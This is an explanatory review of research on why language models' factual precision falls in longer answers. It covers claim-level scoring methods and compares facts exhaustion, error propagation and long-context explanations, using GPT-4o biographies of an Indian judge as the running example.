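# Facts exhaustion: do language models make more errors in long answers because their reliable knowledge runs out?

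## Long answers, checkable claims and three explanations for late errors

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that mix true statements with false ones. A long answer usually contains a larger share of false statements than a short one, and its later parts are usually less accurate than its opening. Researchers disagree about why. One possible explanation is that the model runs out of reliable knowledge about the subject.

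Biographies of little-known people show the pattern on a small scale. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write about the retired Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru at five lengths, from 100 to 500 words. In the 100-word biography, the model correctly wrote that Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010 and left in October 2011. In the 200-word biography, it incorrectly gave 2009 as the year he took the post.

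The pair illustrates the problem but does not settle its cause. The model evidently had the right date available, since it used it in the shorter text, and it gave the right date again at 500 words. A cleaner case of an added detail going wrong is the date on which Kakru joined the High Court of Jammu and Kashmir. At 100, 200 and 300 words the model gave only the year, 1997, which is right. At 400 words it supplied a full date, 7 March 1994, and at 500 words it started his judicial career on 7 July 2000. Both are wrong. (Nor is the shortest biography spotless: all five put Kakru's birth on 25 October 1949, a day early.)

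### How a model writes, and what counts as a hallucination

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the user's request and everything it has written so far. A selection rule then picks one token (Zhao and colleagues always took the most probable), and the program adds it to the text and repeats the computation. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model learns the strategies behind these computations in training, rather than having them written by hand, and its developers mostly do not understand them.

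Without a document or a search tool, the model can draw only on its stored knowledge (what it can state from training alone) and the text already written. That text includes its own earlier sentences, whether true or false. The model can add a correction later, but in ordinary generation it cannot delete a mistake.

A model's stored knowledge is uneven for a statistical reason. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn them well. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't learned it can't work it out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the error rate for such arbitrary facts. After its first stage of training, a model should get them wrong at least as often as the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of all birthdays appear only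 once, the model should give false answers on at least a fifth of birthdays. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), likewise distinguishes one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, from recurring regularities, where they are not. The appointment dates of a minor judge are probably one-off details.

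Such errors are usually called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, typically stated with more confidence than the model's knowledge warrants. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. They also use the common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. The false dates in Kakru's biographies are extrinsic, whereas an error in a summary that contradicts the document in the prompt is intrinsic.

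Kalai and colleagues' bound on how often a model errs holds for any model that fits the distribution of text, however it generates sentences, so they do not blame token-by-token generation itself. The bound does not predict where in a long answer the errors will fall.

### Splitting an answer into claims

To compare short and long answers, researchers need a score that can handle answers that are partly right. Grading a whole answer as true or false doesn't work, because almost every long answer contains some mistake. Grading each sentence is still too coarse. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

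Their unit is the atomic claim (they call it an atomic fact), a short statement that carries one piece of information. A checker compares each atomic claim with a reference source and labels it supported or unsupported. Factual precision is the percentage of claims with the label "supported". If an answer contains S supported and N unsupported claims, then

P = S / (S + N).

Take the 200-word biography's sentence about the promotion. It breaks up into roughly four claims:

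1. Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court.
2. He became Chief Justice in 2009.
3. He held the post until his retirement.
4. He retired in 2011.

Three of the four claims are true, so the sentence's factual precision is 75%. The corresponding sentence in the 100-word biography contains three claims (the post, its start in February 2010 and its end in October 2011), all true, so its precision is 100%. Sentence-level grading would have given the longer version no credit for its three true claims.

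The score depends somewhat on how the answer is split into claims. If the splitter had merged the third and fourth claims, precision would have been 2/3. Language models now do most of the splitting, and they seldom distort the answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two annotators checked 410 automatically extracted claims and found 409 faithful to the original answer, with three claims missing. But the list of claims often changes when the same answer is split again. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran one automatic scorer twice over the same answers and got identical lists for fewer than half of the answers.

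Factual precision also depends on assumptions that Min and colleagues state. Every claim counts equally, so a wrong birth date lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. There must be no debate about whether the source supports a claim, and the source must not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, which is one reason so much of the evidence on long answers consists of biographies. The average excludes answers in which the model declines to respond.

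### Three automatic checkers

Human checking is slow and cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version of FActScore. A language model splits the biography into claims. For each claim, the program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and gives them, along with the claim, to a second language model, which classifies the claim as true or false. One variant also tests statistically how predictable the claim's words are from Wikipedia text, and accepts the claim only if it passes both checks.

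Zhao and colleagues object that FActScore checks claims against a single page, usually the subject's own. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, the claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* counts as unsupported because it appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. Claims taken out of context are also a problem, because nobody can check "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film is meant.

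*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which checks claims against Google results instead of a single page. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it stands on its own, and discards those that are irrelevant to the question. It then runs a series of searches for each remaining claim (five by default) before deciding whether the claim is supported. BAFE, or Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation, is Zhao and colleagues' compromise between the two approaches. It first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites it, runs one Google search, and compares it with the titles and snippets of the top five results. A claim that fails both steps counts as an error.

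To compare the three, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from 18 biographies, and took the majority vote as correct.

| Checker | Evidence for each claim | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | One Wikipedia page | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | Repeated Google searches | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
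| BAFE | A Wikipedia page, then one Google search if needed | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

BAFE's designers ran this test themselves, on a small number of answers, and other tests give different figures. Wei and colleagues report that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, and that SAFE was right in 76 of the 100 disagreements they re-examined. Min and colleagues report that their estimates came within two percentage points of the human score, but that figure measures something different from FActScore's 70%. They compared average scores, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. They also picked the best variant for each model, and their annotators, like the program, relied on Wikipedia.

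### When "unsupported" does not mean false

A checker who finds no support for a true claim gives it the same label as an invented one. This can happen when the claim is obscure, because the Wikipedia page may omit it and a search may return nothing useful. Min and colleagues found that an annotator had marked as unsupported the true claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, because the newspaper's page mentions it but Arbore's does not. Some of Zhao and colleagues' annotators, who could search the whole internet, missed the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla's Konex Award for much the same reason.

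Such cases are common. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a checker that extracts only claims one could plausibly verify and compares each with up to ten search results. Human annotators judged 320 of these claims against the results and found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as "unsupported". *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports the two categories separately for six models and three sets of questions, and in every case inconclusive claims far outnumbered contradicted ones.

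The choice of source alone can change the result substantially. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points. Checkers also misread the evidence they find, mostly by rejecting claims they should accept, so measured precision is, if anything, too low. Two annotators audited VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they upheld 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

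A checker may reject true claims more often in long answers than in short ones. An equal rate would do little harm here, since it would lower the scores of both roughly alike. But the details a model adds when it writes more are likely to be more obscure, and a search is most likely to find nothing on obscure details. Part of a measured fall in precision could then come from the checker rather than the model. BAFE's second step reduces this risk, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may still miss specialised knowledge.

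### Coverage and F1@K

Another weakness of factual precision is that a model can raise it by writing less. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the model with the highest precision on biographies typically wrote a single short sentence, with an average of 0.4 supported claims. Even a longer answer can be wholly accurate but leave out important information. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

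What such answers lack is coverage, also called recall: how many of the supported claims a reader would want are actually in the answer. Nobody has a complete list of those claims for an open question, so Wei and colleagues replaced the list with a number. K stands for how many supported claims a reader would like to have, and coverage becomes

R = min(S / K, 1).

It rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, and then stops. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage:

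F1@K = 2PR / (P + R) if S > 0, and 0 if S = 0.

Suppose K is 20. An answer with 10 claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R = 0.5, and scores 0.67. An answer with 30 claims, 24 of them supported, has P = 0.8 and R = 1, and scores higher, at 0.89, despite being less precise. With 40 claims, 28 of them supported, precision drops to 0.7, coverage stays at 1, and the score falls to 0.82. Whether extra length raises the score therefore depends on K, which is somewhat arbitrary. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of the models under test. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models shifts the median enough to change F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

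The formula also counts any supported claim towards K, including repetitions and true statements irrelevant to the question. Jafari and colleagues go back to using an actual list of facts. They extract reference facts from retrieved documents, rank them by importance, and measure what share of them the answer contains. This is closer to what coverage means, but the result depends on which documents the search finds.

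### Three explanations

Min and colleagues found lower precision in the later parts of biographies and suggested two possible reasons: models mention well-documented facts first, and early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues later ran experiments that varied the requested length, and set out three explanations.

Facts exhaustion is the explanation that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first, so a longer answer has to include less certain details. On this account, the 400-word biography of Kakru contains a false appointment date because the model had already used the safer facts about him and still had more to write.

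Error propagation, also called snowballing or self-conditioning, is the explanation that a false statement makes later false statements more likely. If the model wrongly dated Kakru's appointment to 1994, it would be more likely to misdate his promotion a few sentences later.

The long-context explanation is that accuracy falls because the model must condition on more preceding text, whatever that text says. If so, the model would be more likely to get the same date wrong after 400 words than after 50, even if every statement in those 400 words were true.

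## The argument step by step, and what would tell it from its rivals

Facts exhaustion is an argument with four premises:

1. A model has only limited reliable knowledge of a topic.
2. Its more reliable facts tend to come first.
3. Something makes it write more than those facts can fill.
4. When they run out, it guesses instead of stopping.

If any of the four steps fails, the model may still make mistakes, but facts exhaustion no longer explains why the share of mistakes would grow with length.

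### What each premise adds

The argument requires that a model's reliable knowledge of a topic be limited. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on a fact as widely repeated as Einstein's birthday, whereas another person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary. Whether a long answer exhausts the model's reliable knowledge depends on how much the model knows relative to the answer's length. A model can probably write 500 words about Einstein using only well-documented facts, but GPT-4o had gone beyond such facts by 400 words when writing about Nisar Ahmad Kakru.

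Limited knowledge explains why a model makes errors, but not why its error rate rises in longer answers. Suppose a model knew twenty things about a person, some well and some badly, and mentioned them in random order. Its five-claim and twenty-claim answers would then have the same expected precision. For precision to fall with length, the model has to state the facts it knows better first. Min and colleagues suggest that it does, because the facts mentioned early in a biography, such as nationality and profession, are also the ones repeated most in training text. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) gives some sign of this in lists as well, reporting that the order of correct, invented and repeated items within a single answer is far from random.

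The pressure to write more may come from a user who asks for 500 words or from the model's own customary length. When Min and colleagues asked for biographies of the same 500 people with the same short request, GPT-4 averaged 61 claims per biography, ChatGPT 37 and the smaller open model Alpaca 13B 17. If a model instead wrote only as much as it knew, it would write a page about Einstein and two lines about Kakru, and the two might be equally accurate. Longer answers could even be more accurate on average, since they would mostly concern better-documented people. Comparing long and short answers without controlling their length is therefore weak evidence about whether facts exhaustion occurs, so experimenters prefer to set the length themselves.

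A model that has run out of facts and must keep writing can still avoid false claims. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of Kakru spends one twenty-word sentence on his commitment to justice and fairness and the respect of his peers, almost none of which can be checked. A model can also repeat itself or be vaguer, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of writing "sometime in autumn" instead of a date. Or it can abstain when it is uncertain, which is why Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable. If models always did one of these things, exhaustion would lead to padding, with fewer checkable claims per sentence but no change in precision. The argument therefore works only if the model gives specific details beyond its knowledge, which training and grading that reward guesses would encourage.

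### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows how the premises produce a falling curve. Number the claims in an answer in the order in which they appear, and let p(k) be the probability that claim k is true. The expected precision of an answer with n claims is the mean of these probabilities:

P(n) = [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(n)] / n.

Now suppose that each claim is slightly less reliable than the one before it, with p(k) = 1 − 0.02k.

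| Claims in the answer | Expected true claims | Expected precision | Chance that the last claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 94% | 90% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | 15.8 | 79% | 60% |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody measured the 0.02, and the straight line can't hold for long, since it reaches zero at the fiftieth claim.

The table does bring out how much an average conceals. A reader who learns that precision is 79% may assume that any given sentence is about 79% likely to be right, but the twentieth claim has only a 60% chance. The same goes for the effect of lengthening an answer. Going from ten claims to twenty lowers precision by ten percentage points, which doesn't sound drastic. The precision of the added claims is much lower than either total suggests. For an answer that grows from m claims to n, it is

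[nP(n) − mP(m)] / (n − m),

which here gives (15.8 − 8.9) / 10, or 69%. The longer answer contains about seven more true claims and three more false ones. A modest length effect can therefore hide rather poor additions, and studies that report only the overall precision of short and long answers understate how bad the extra material is.

How fast precision falls with length should depend on the subject. If we replace the slope of 0.02 with a general slope c, the expected precision is 1 − c(n + 1)/2. For a famous person, c might be 0.005, and a twenty-claim biography would still be about 95% accurate. For an obscure person, c might be 0.04, and a biography of the same length would be 58% accurate. Facts exhaustion therefore predicts that, at ordinary lengths, length will have almost no effect on precision when the model knows a great deal about the subject.

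### Versions of the hypothesis

People who accept all four premises can still interpret them differently. Zhao and colleagues write that a model prioritises its more reliable knowledge, which suggests that confidence determines the order in which it states facts. Min and colleagues need only the weaker claim that early facts are common ones. Biographies conventionally open with birth, nationality and profession, and a model trained on many biographies will follow that convention whether or not it is confident of the details.

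The two ideas agree about most openings, but probably not about Kakru's. His birth date stands in the second sentence of the 100-word biography, where convention puts it, and it is wrong. A model that led with its surest facts would presumably have started with the court he presided over, which it got right. (Presumably, because a model can also be confident of a wrong date.)

Some indirect evidence suggests that prominence affects the order in which a model lists items more than confidence does. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had a model list up to twenty wrong answers to a question and rate the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. Answers with more Wikipedia page views tended to come earlier in the list, but the order did not correlate significantly with the ratings. The evidence is indirect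 because the prompt asked for wrong answers rather than facts for a biography, and the plausibility of a wrong answer differs from a model's confidence that a fact is true. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model lists facts in order of certainty.

If a model puts the claims it is most confident about first, the last claims should be the least reliable, whatever the subject. But a model that follows a conventional order, such as chronology, could well become more accurate as it recounts the life of someone who became famous at sixty.

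A claim's position in an answer is also easy to confuse with the answer length at which the claim first appears. A 400-word biography can add detail to statements already in the 300-word version, as well as new text at the end. For example, GPT-4o's wrong date for Kakru's first judicial appointment replaced a bare year. Comparing short and long answers would catch this kind of error, but comparing early and late positions would miss it if it fell early in the text. Evidence that errors increase with answer length therefore doesn't necessarily show that they increase towards the end of an answer, or the reverse.

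In the worked example, reliability falls a little with every claim. But a model might instead know a handful of facts well and have only general expectations about the rest (an Indian judge probably took a law degree and probably practised before his appointment). Its guesses would then be about equally good wherever they came in the answer. Suppose the first five claims are each 95% likely to be true and every later one 70%. Expected precision is then 82.5% for ten claims, 76% for twenty and 73% for forty. It keeps falling, even though the later claims are all equally reliable, because the first five make up a smaller share of a longer answer. The precision of the added claims would distinguish this pattern from a gradual decline, since it would stay at 70%.

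Finally, what runs out may be access to knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. A model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, where they tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model has encoded a fact, they show it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They count the fact as encoded if most of the gradable responses on either task are right. To test whether the model can recall the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions about it, two in each direction. They count the fact as recalled if the model gets all four right most of the time.

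GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones, but it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 85% of the popular ones. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so models may have encoded a smaller share of the facts it leaves out.

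If these results carry over to long answers, "reliable knowledge" in the first premise should mean what a model can reliably recall. This makes the hypothesis more plausible for strong models, which otherwise seem to have learned too much to run out so soon. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because recall depends on the surrounding text. The set of facts a model can recall can therefore change as it writes, and a well-chosen earlier sentence might help it recall a detail it otherwise couldn't.

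### Why a falling curve is not enough

Min and colleagues offered two causes for the same decline, and they could not have determined from the decline alone which was right. Under the long-context explanation, p(k) in the worked example would still fall by 0.02 per claim, but because the preceding text is getting longer rather than because the model knows the later facts less reliably.

Error propagation comes very close too. Suppose a model knows all twenty facts equally well. Each claim is 97% likely to be true as long as everything before it is true, but only 30% likely once the answer contains a falsehood. The expected precision of n claims is then

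P(n) = 0.3 + 0.67 × (1 − 0.97ⁿ) / (0.03n),

or 93% for five claims, 89% for ten and 81% for twenty. Facts exhaustion gave 94%, 89% and 79%. With real answers and imperfect checkers, it would be hard to tell these two curves apart.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) makes perhaps the strongest case for error propagation. It tries to learn more from ordinary answers by using the error rate at the start to measure what the model doesn't know, and the rise from start to end to measure the damage done while writing. The division is useful, but this reading assumes that the model knows the later facts as well as the earlier ones. According to the second premise of the facts-exhaustion argument, the later facts are less familiar to the model, so the rise would also reflect gaps in its knowledge.

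A more promising test is whether errors follow one another. Chakrabarti compares how often unsupported claims directly follow other unsupported claims with how often they follow supported ones. Obscure subjects alone could produce a difference, since nearly everything a model writes about them may be wrong, so the comparison includes a sample restricted to answers that contain both kinds of claim. Unsupported claims are 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, depending on model size.

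Yet facts exhaustion can produce such a ratio with no propagation at all. Take the twenty-claim answer with p(k) = 1 − 0.02k, and let each claim be true or false independently of the others. Over many such answers, 28% of the claims that come after a false claim are false, compared with 20.5% of those that come after a true one. The ratio is 1.37, simply because false claims gather towards the end. Restricting the comparison to mixed answers hardly helps, since more than 99% of the twenty-claim answers in this example are mixed. A convincing version of the comparison would have to hold position fixed as well. (Chakrabarti also intervenes while the model is writing, and this objection doesn't touch that experiment.)

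### Tests that could separate the explanations

Since the three explanations agree about the curve, the useful experiments change one thing that they disagree about. Six such changes are worth distinguishing.

| Test | Facts exhaustion | Error propagation | Long-context explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the topic midway | Precision recovers, because the new topic has its own easy facts | Precision stays low as far as the earlier errors bear on the new topic | Precision keeps falling |
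| Put familiar true facts in the prompt and ask for others | Precision is low from the first sentence | Precision starts high, because the prompt contains no errors | Precision drops only as much as with unrelated text of the same length |
| Correct or falsify the opening | Later precision hardly changes | A correction raises later precision and a falsehood lowers it | No change if the length stays the same |
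| Add irrelevant true text before the answer | No change | No change | Precision falls |
| Ask for the late claim alone in a fresh conversation | The model is usually still wrong or unsure | The model is often right | The model is often right |
| Compare well-known with obscure subjects | Precision falls sooner and more steeply for obscure subjects | The fall is the same once early errors are equally common | The fall is the same at the same length |

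The predictions are for each explanation in its pure form, and most of the tests need a control before a result means much.

A natural way to test whether an answer has used up its easy facts is to change the topic. Zhao and colleagues vary the number of topics while keeping the total length at about 400 words, so length alone can't explain a difference in accuracy. But a new topic may also be unaffected by earlier errors. For example, a false birth year can distort the dates of someone's schooling but have no bearing on the films they later directed. If accuracy recovers when the topic changes, error propagation within each topic could therefore also explain it, and only a separate test of the opening could rule that out.

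Supplying true facts in the prompt is a more direct test, at least in principle, because it takes away the easy material without adding errors. The comparison should be a prompt with the same number of true facts about someone else, to control for the extra text. Calderon and colleagues' work suggests that the supplied facts may also help the model recall related ones, which would raise precision and make exhaustion look weaker than it is. The checker would also have to ignore any claim that repeats the prompt.

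Correcting an early error changes more than the truth of one sentence, so a drop in later errors doesn't by itself show that the first error caused them. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers in which a model had stated a wrong fact and built further claims on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there, which roughly halved the share of answers with a later error. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. They suggest that either any replacement breaks up the story that the original error supported, or some of the later errors were separate inventions that a new opening happened to make less likely. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Because they had selected answers in which the model had already built on the error, a fresh continuation was also likely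 to look better whatever it started from.

A test of how preceding text affects accuracy has to separate the effect of the text's length from the effect of its errors, because the longer a model's own text is, the more errors it will contain. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does this for tasks that run over many turns. The experimenters first replace the model's history with an error-free one, so any remaining fall in accuracy between the first turn and, say, the hundredth must come from the length of the context. They then measure accuracy at the hundredth turn while adding more and more errors to the history. With the length fixed, a further fall suggests that the errors are the cause. The same procedure would work for biographies, with paragraphs in place of turns, though somebody would have to write convincing true and false versions of each paragraph.

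Probably the simplest test is to ask for a late claim on its own. If the model gets the fact right in a fresh conversation, missing knowledge can't explain the error in the long answer. GPT-4o might well get the date of Kakru's promotion to Chief Justice right in this test, since it gave the correct date at 100 words and a wrong one at 200. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact, or the bare question may have failed to elicit it. Sadi and colleagues' models answered only 2 of the 111 items correctly in isolation, and they conclude that the models didn't know the facts. That is the more likely explanation, since the questions were deliberately obscure, but confirming it would take a passage-completion test like Calderon and colleagues'.

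The wording of the questions also matters, because "When did he win the award?" assumes that there was an award. If the model invented the award in the long answer, no date can be right, so it is better to ask whether he won any awards. Sadi and colleagues also had to rephrase their questions, because a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer to the same wording. Sampling several answers to each question would show whether the model's answer is settled or a new guess each time.

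Facts exhaustion predicts that precision starts to decline earlier in an answer about an obscure subject, such as a minor judge, than in one about a film star. Lower overall precision for the judge wouldn't distinguish it from its rivals, because all three explanations are consistent with a model knowing less about obscure subjects. Min and colleagues report that precision falls as subjects get rarer and as the text goes on, but they analyze the two effects separately. Testing the prediction requires measuring precision by position for common and rare subjects separately. The answers compared should also have equally accurate openings, because early errors are more likely on obscure subjects and could lead to later ones through propagation.

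### When several causes act together

More than one explanation can be true. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) shows two causes of error in a task where facts can't run out. The model has to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G, and the reverse). The rule is given and each correct letter depends only on the input, so the experimenters can make earlier right answers wrong, or wrong ones right, without changing what the next letter should be. Earlier errors made the model less accurate on the next letter. Longer answers also reduced accuracy, although the experimenters estimated that effect statistically instead of varying the length directly.

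The length effect also levelled off early, with 95% of the drop complete after about 67 letters. So a steep early drop followed by a flat stretch doesn't prove that a model has used up a small stock of reliable facts. The DNA task can't show how much exhaustion would add to the errors in a biography, where the model has to supply the content itself.

In a biography, these causes of error could reinforce one another. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes error propagation as a shift in context, in which one mistake makes the text less like the text the model learned from. A shortage of reliable facts is an obvious candidate for the cause of the first mistake. A model might guess the date of Kakru's first appointment because it has run out of reliable facts, and then change the date of his promotion to fit the guess.

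In such a case, it is hard to say how many of the errors are due to each cause. Supplying the right appointment date in advance would prevent both errors, while correcting the guess as soon as it appears would prevent only the second. The wrong promotion date could therefore be counted under both causes, so the effects measured in separate experiments can add up to more than 100% of the errors. The mix of causes may also change with length, since an effect too small to notice over 500 words could matter over 5,000.

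## Errors and confidence from the start to the end of ordinary answers

Most evidence on late errors comes from researchers who let a model write at its usual length and then check its claims from start to finish. All three explanations predict that accuracy will decline over such answers, so measurements of confidence are more informative. If a model uses its reliable knowledge first, its confidence should be lower for later claims, and low mainly for claims that are wrong.

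### Precision by position and rarity

Min and colleagues documented the decline in 2023 in OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and in PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. They asked each system for biographies of 183 people of varied nationality and fame, and human annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. Average precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. All three were significantly less accurate later in the biographies, though Min and colleagues plot this result without giving the values.

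ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for those mentioned least, and even PerplexityAI's fell by half as subjects became rarer. ChatGPT also declined to write 14% of the biographies, and the averages leave these out. If it mostly declined when the subject was obscure, as seems likely, 16% is too high an estimate of its precision on the people mentioned least.

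The scoring may account for part of the decline with position. Annotators could label a claim supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and irrelevant claims counted against precision. They labeled about 14% of InstructGPT's claims and 10% of ChatGPT's irrelevant, mostly because the claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim, which is a mild form of error propagation. For instance, if a biography invents a film, nobody can check who directed it. A dependent claim has to come after the one it depends on, so these labels are more common later in the text.

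Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, plotted the three labels separately for the same ChatGPT biographies and found that unsupported claims still became more common towards the end. They calculated the share of each label in every sentence, gave each sentence a relative position (the third of six is at 50%), and averaged the shares within each fifth of the text.

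This way of dividing the text probably makes the opening look more accurate than it is. A sentence falls in the first fifth only if its position is below 20%, so only biographies with at least six sentences contribute to it. Shorter biographies, which are more likely to be about little-known people, count only towards the later parts. In biographies of six to ten sentences, the first fifth is just the opening sentence, and ChatGPT's biographies averaged about eight sentences.

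The first sentence of a biography usually states who the person is, which is easy to get right. In GPT-4o's biographies, Zhao and colleagues measured a precision of 97.1% in the first sentence, 92.0% in the second and 90.8% in everything after the first. Most of the drop occurred between the first and second sentences. A model that is reliable on a few facts and about equally unreliable on the rest would produce this pattern, but so would any model whose first sentences contain easier kinds of claim.

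Late claims differ from early ones in type as well as position. Biographies start with nationality and profession, then move on to dates, awards and minor roles, and many end with general praise that a checker could reasonably accept or reject. A fairer comparison would match claims by type, comparing early dates with late dates and early awards with late awards.

Another approach is to set the order of the facts in the prompt. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, put five factual questions in each of 600 prompts and found that the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 51.3% on the first requested fact to 30.1% on the fifth. This fall can't have come from the models choosing to give their most reliable facts first. But a language model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles, and it may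 have put the easier ones first.

Evidence from whole answers of different lengths was less systematic at this stage. Wei and colleagues also saw precision decline in longer outputs but, according to Zhao and colleagues, did not investigate the effect systematically. Zhao and colleagues also cite Zhou and colleagues (2024), who instead found that longer descriptions did not contain more hallucinations.

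### Asking a model about its own claims

Tu and colleagues then tested whether models could tell which of their own claims were wrong. They gave each atomic claim back to the model that had written it, using three prompts. The simplest showed the claim and asked whether it was true or false. The second turned the claim into a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. For example, "Lanny Flaherty is an American" became "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" with the answer "American". The third added the option "None of the above" to the second prompt.

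They calculate two shares from the replies. "Self-known", K, is the share of supported claims that the model judges correct. "Self-unknown", U, is the share of unsupported claims that it judges incorrect. A model that made no errors in these judgements would score 100% on both.

ChatGPT gave similar results with the first two prompts. When "None of the above" was an option, it no longer accepted many of the supported claims it had accepted before, and this happened more often with claims from later in the biography. Almost none of its judgments of unsupported claims changed. Tu and colleagues interpret the increase in changed judgments as a sign that ChatGPT's confidence falls as the text goes on. They use the prompt with "None of the above" in all their later tests.

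This evidence is weak, because the extra option made ChatGPT reject more true claims without catching more false ones. The trend could also arise because the questions about later claims are vaguer. "None of the above" is a sensible reply to a vague question, which is partly why Tu and colleagues recommend the option. A precise question is easier to write about someone's nationality than about his commitment to justice, and claims about qualities like the latter may be more common late in a biography.

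Six newer models showed less sign of falling confidence on the same test. Tu and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral Large for biographies of 500 people, removed the refusals, and scored the rest with an automatic version of FActScore. Precision was generally highest at the start, though it hardly changed for the two Mistral models. Self-known and self-unknown did not change much through the text. Self-known averaged only about 50% even for the strongest models, which means they rejected about half of their own supported claims when asked.

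The number of unsupported claims nevertheless rose clearly towards the end, even for the Mistral models. When errors are rare, their number can rise while precision looks steady. If precision falls from 95% to 90%, for example, the line on a chart barely moves, but the number of errors per hundred claims doubles.

The steady self-known score is some evidence against facts exhaustion. A model that was running out of reliable knowledge should be less sure of even its true claims late in an answer, and should reject more of them when asked. Error propagation predicts no such change, because it assumes the model knows the late facts as well as the early ones. ChatGPT's changed judgments therefore fit facts exhaustion better than the newer models' steady scores do. However, a choice between "true", "false" and "none of the above" is a crude measure of confidence, and would miss a fall from, say,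 95% to 75% if the model still answered "true".

Tu and colleagues attribute the decline to both diminished knowledge and error propagation, but they have no experiment that separates the two. In the version they presented at a workshop in 2025, they call the rise in unsupported claims a likely artifact of long-form generation.

### The formula linking self-judgment and precision

The preprint also derives a formula for precision, P, from the two shares:

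P = (1 − U) / (2 − U − K).

It assumes that the model is not overconfident, in the sense that the share of its claims it accepts equals the share that are actually supported. The model accepts a fraction K of its supported claims, which make up P of the answer, and a fraction 1 − U of its unsupported claims, which make up 1 − P. Setting the total equal to P gives

KP + (1 − U)(1 − P) = P,

and solving for P gives the formula. A model with K = 0.8 and U = 0.5 would have a precision of 0.5 / 0.7, or 71%.

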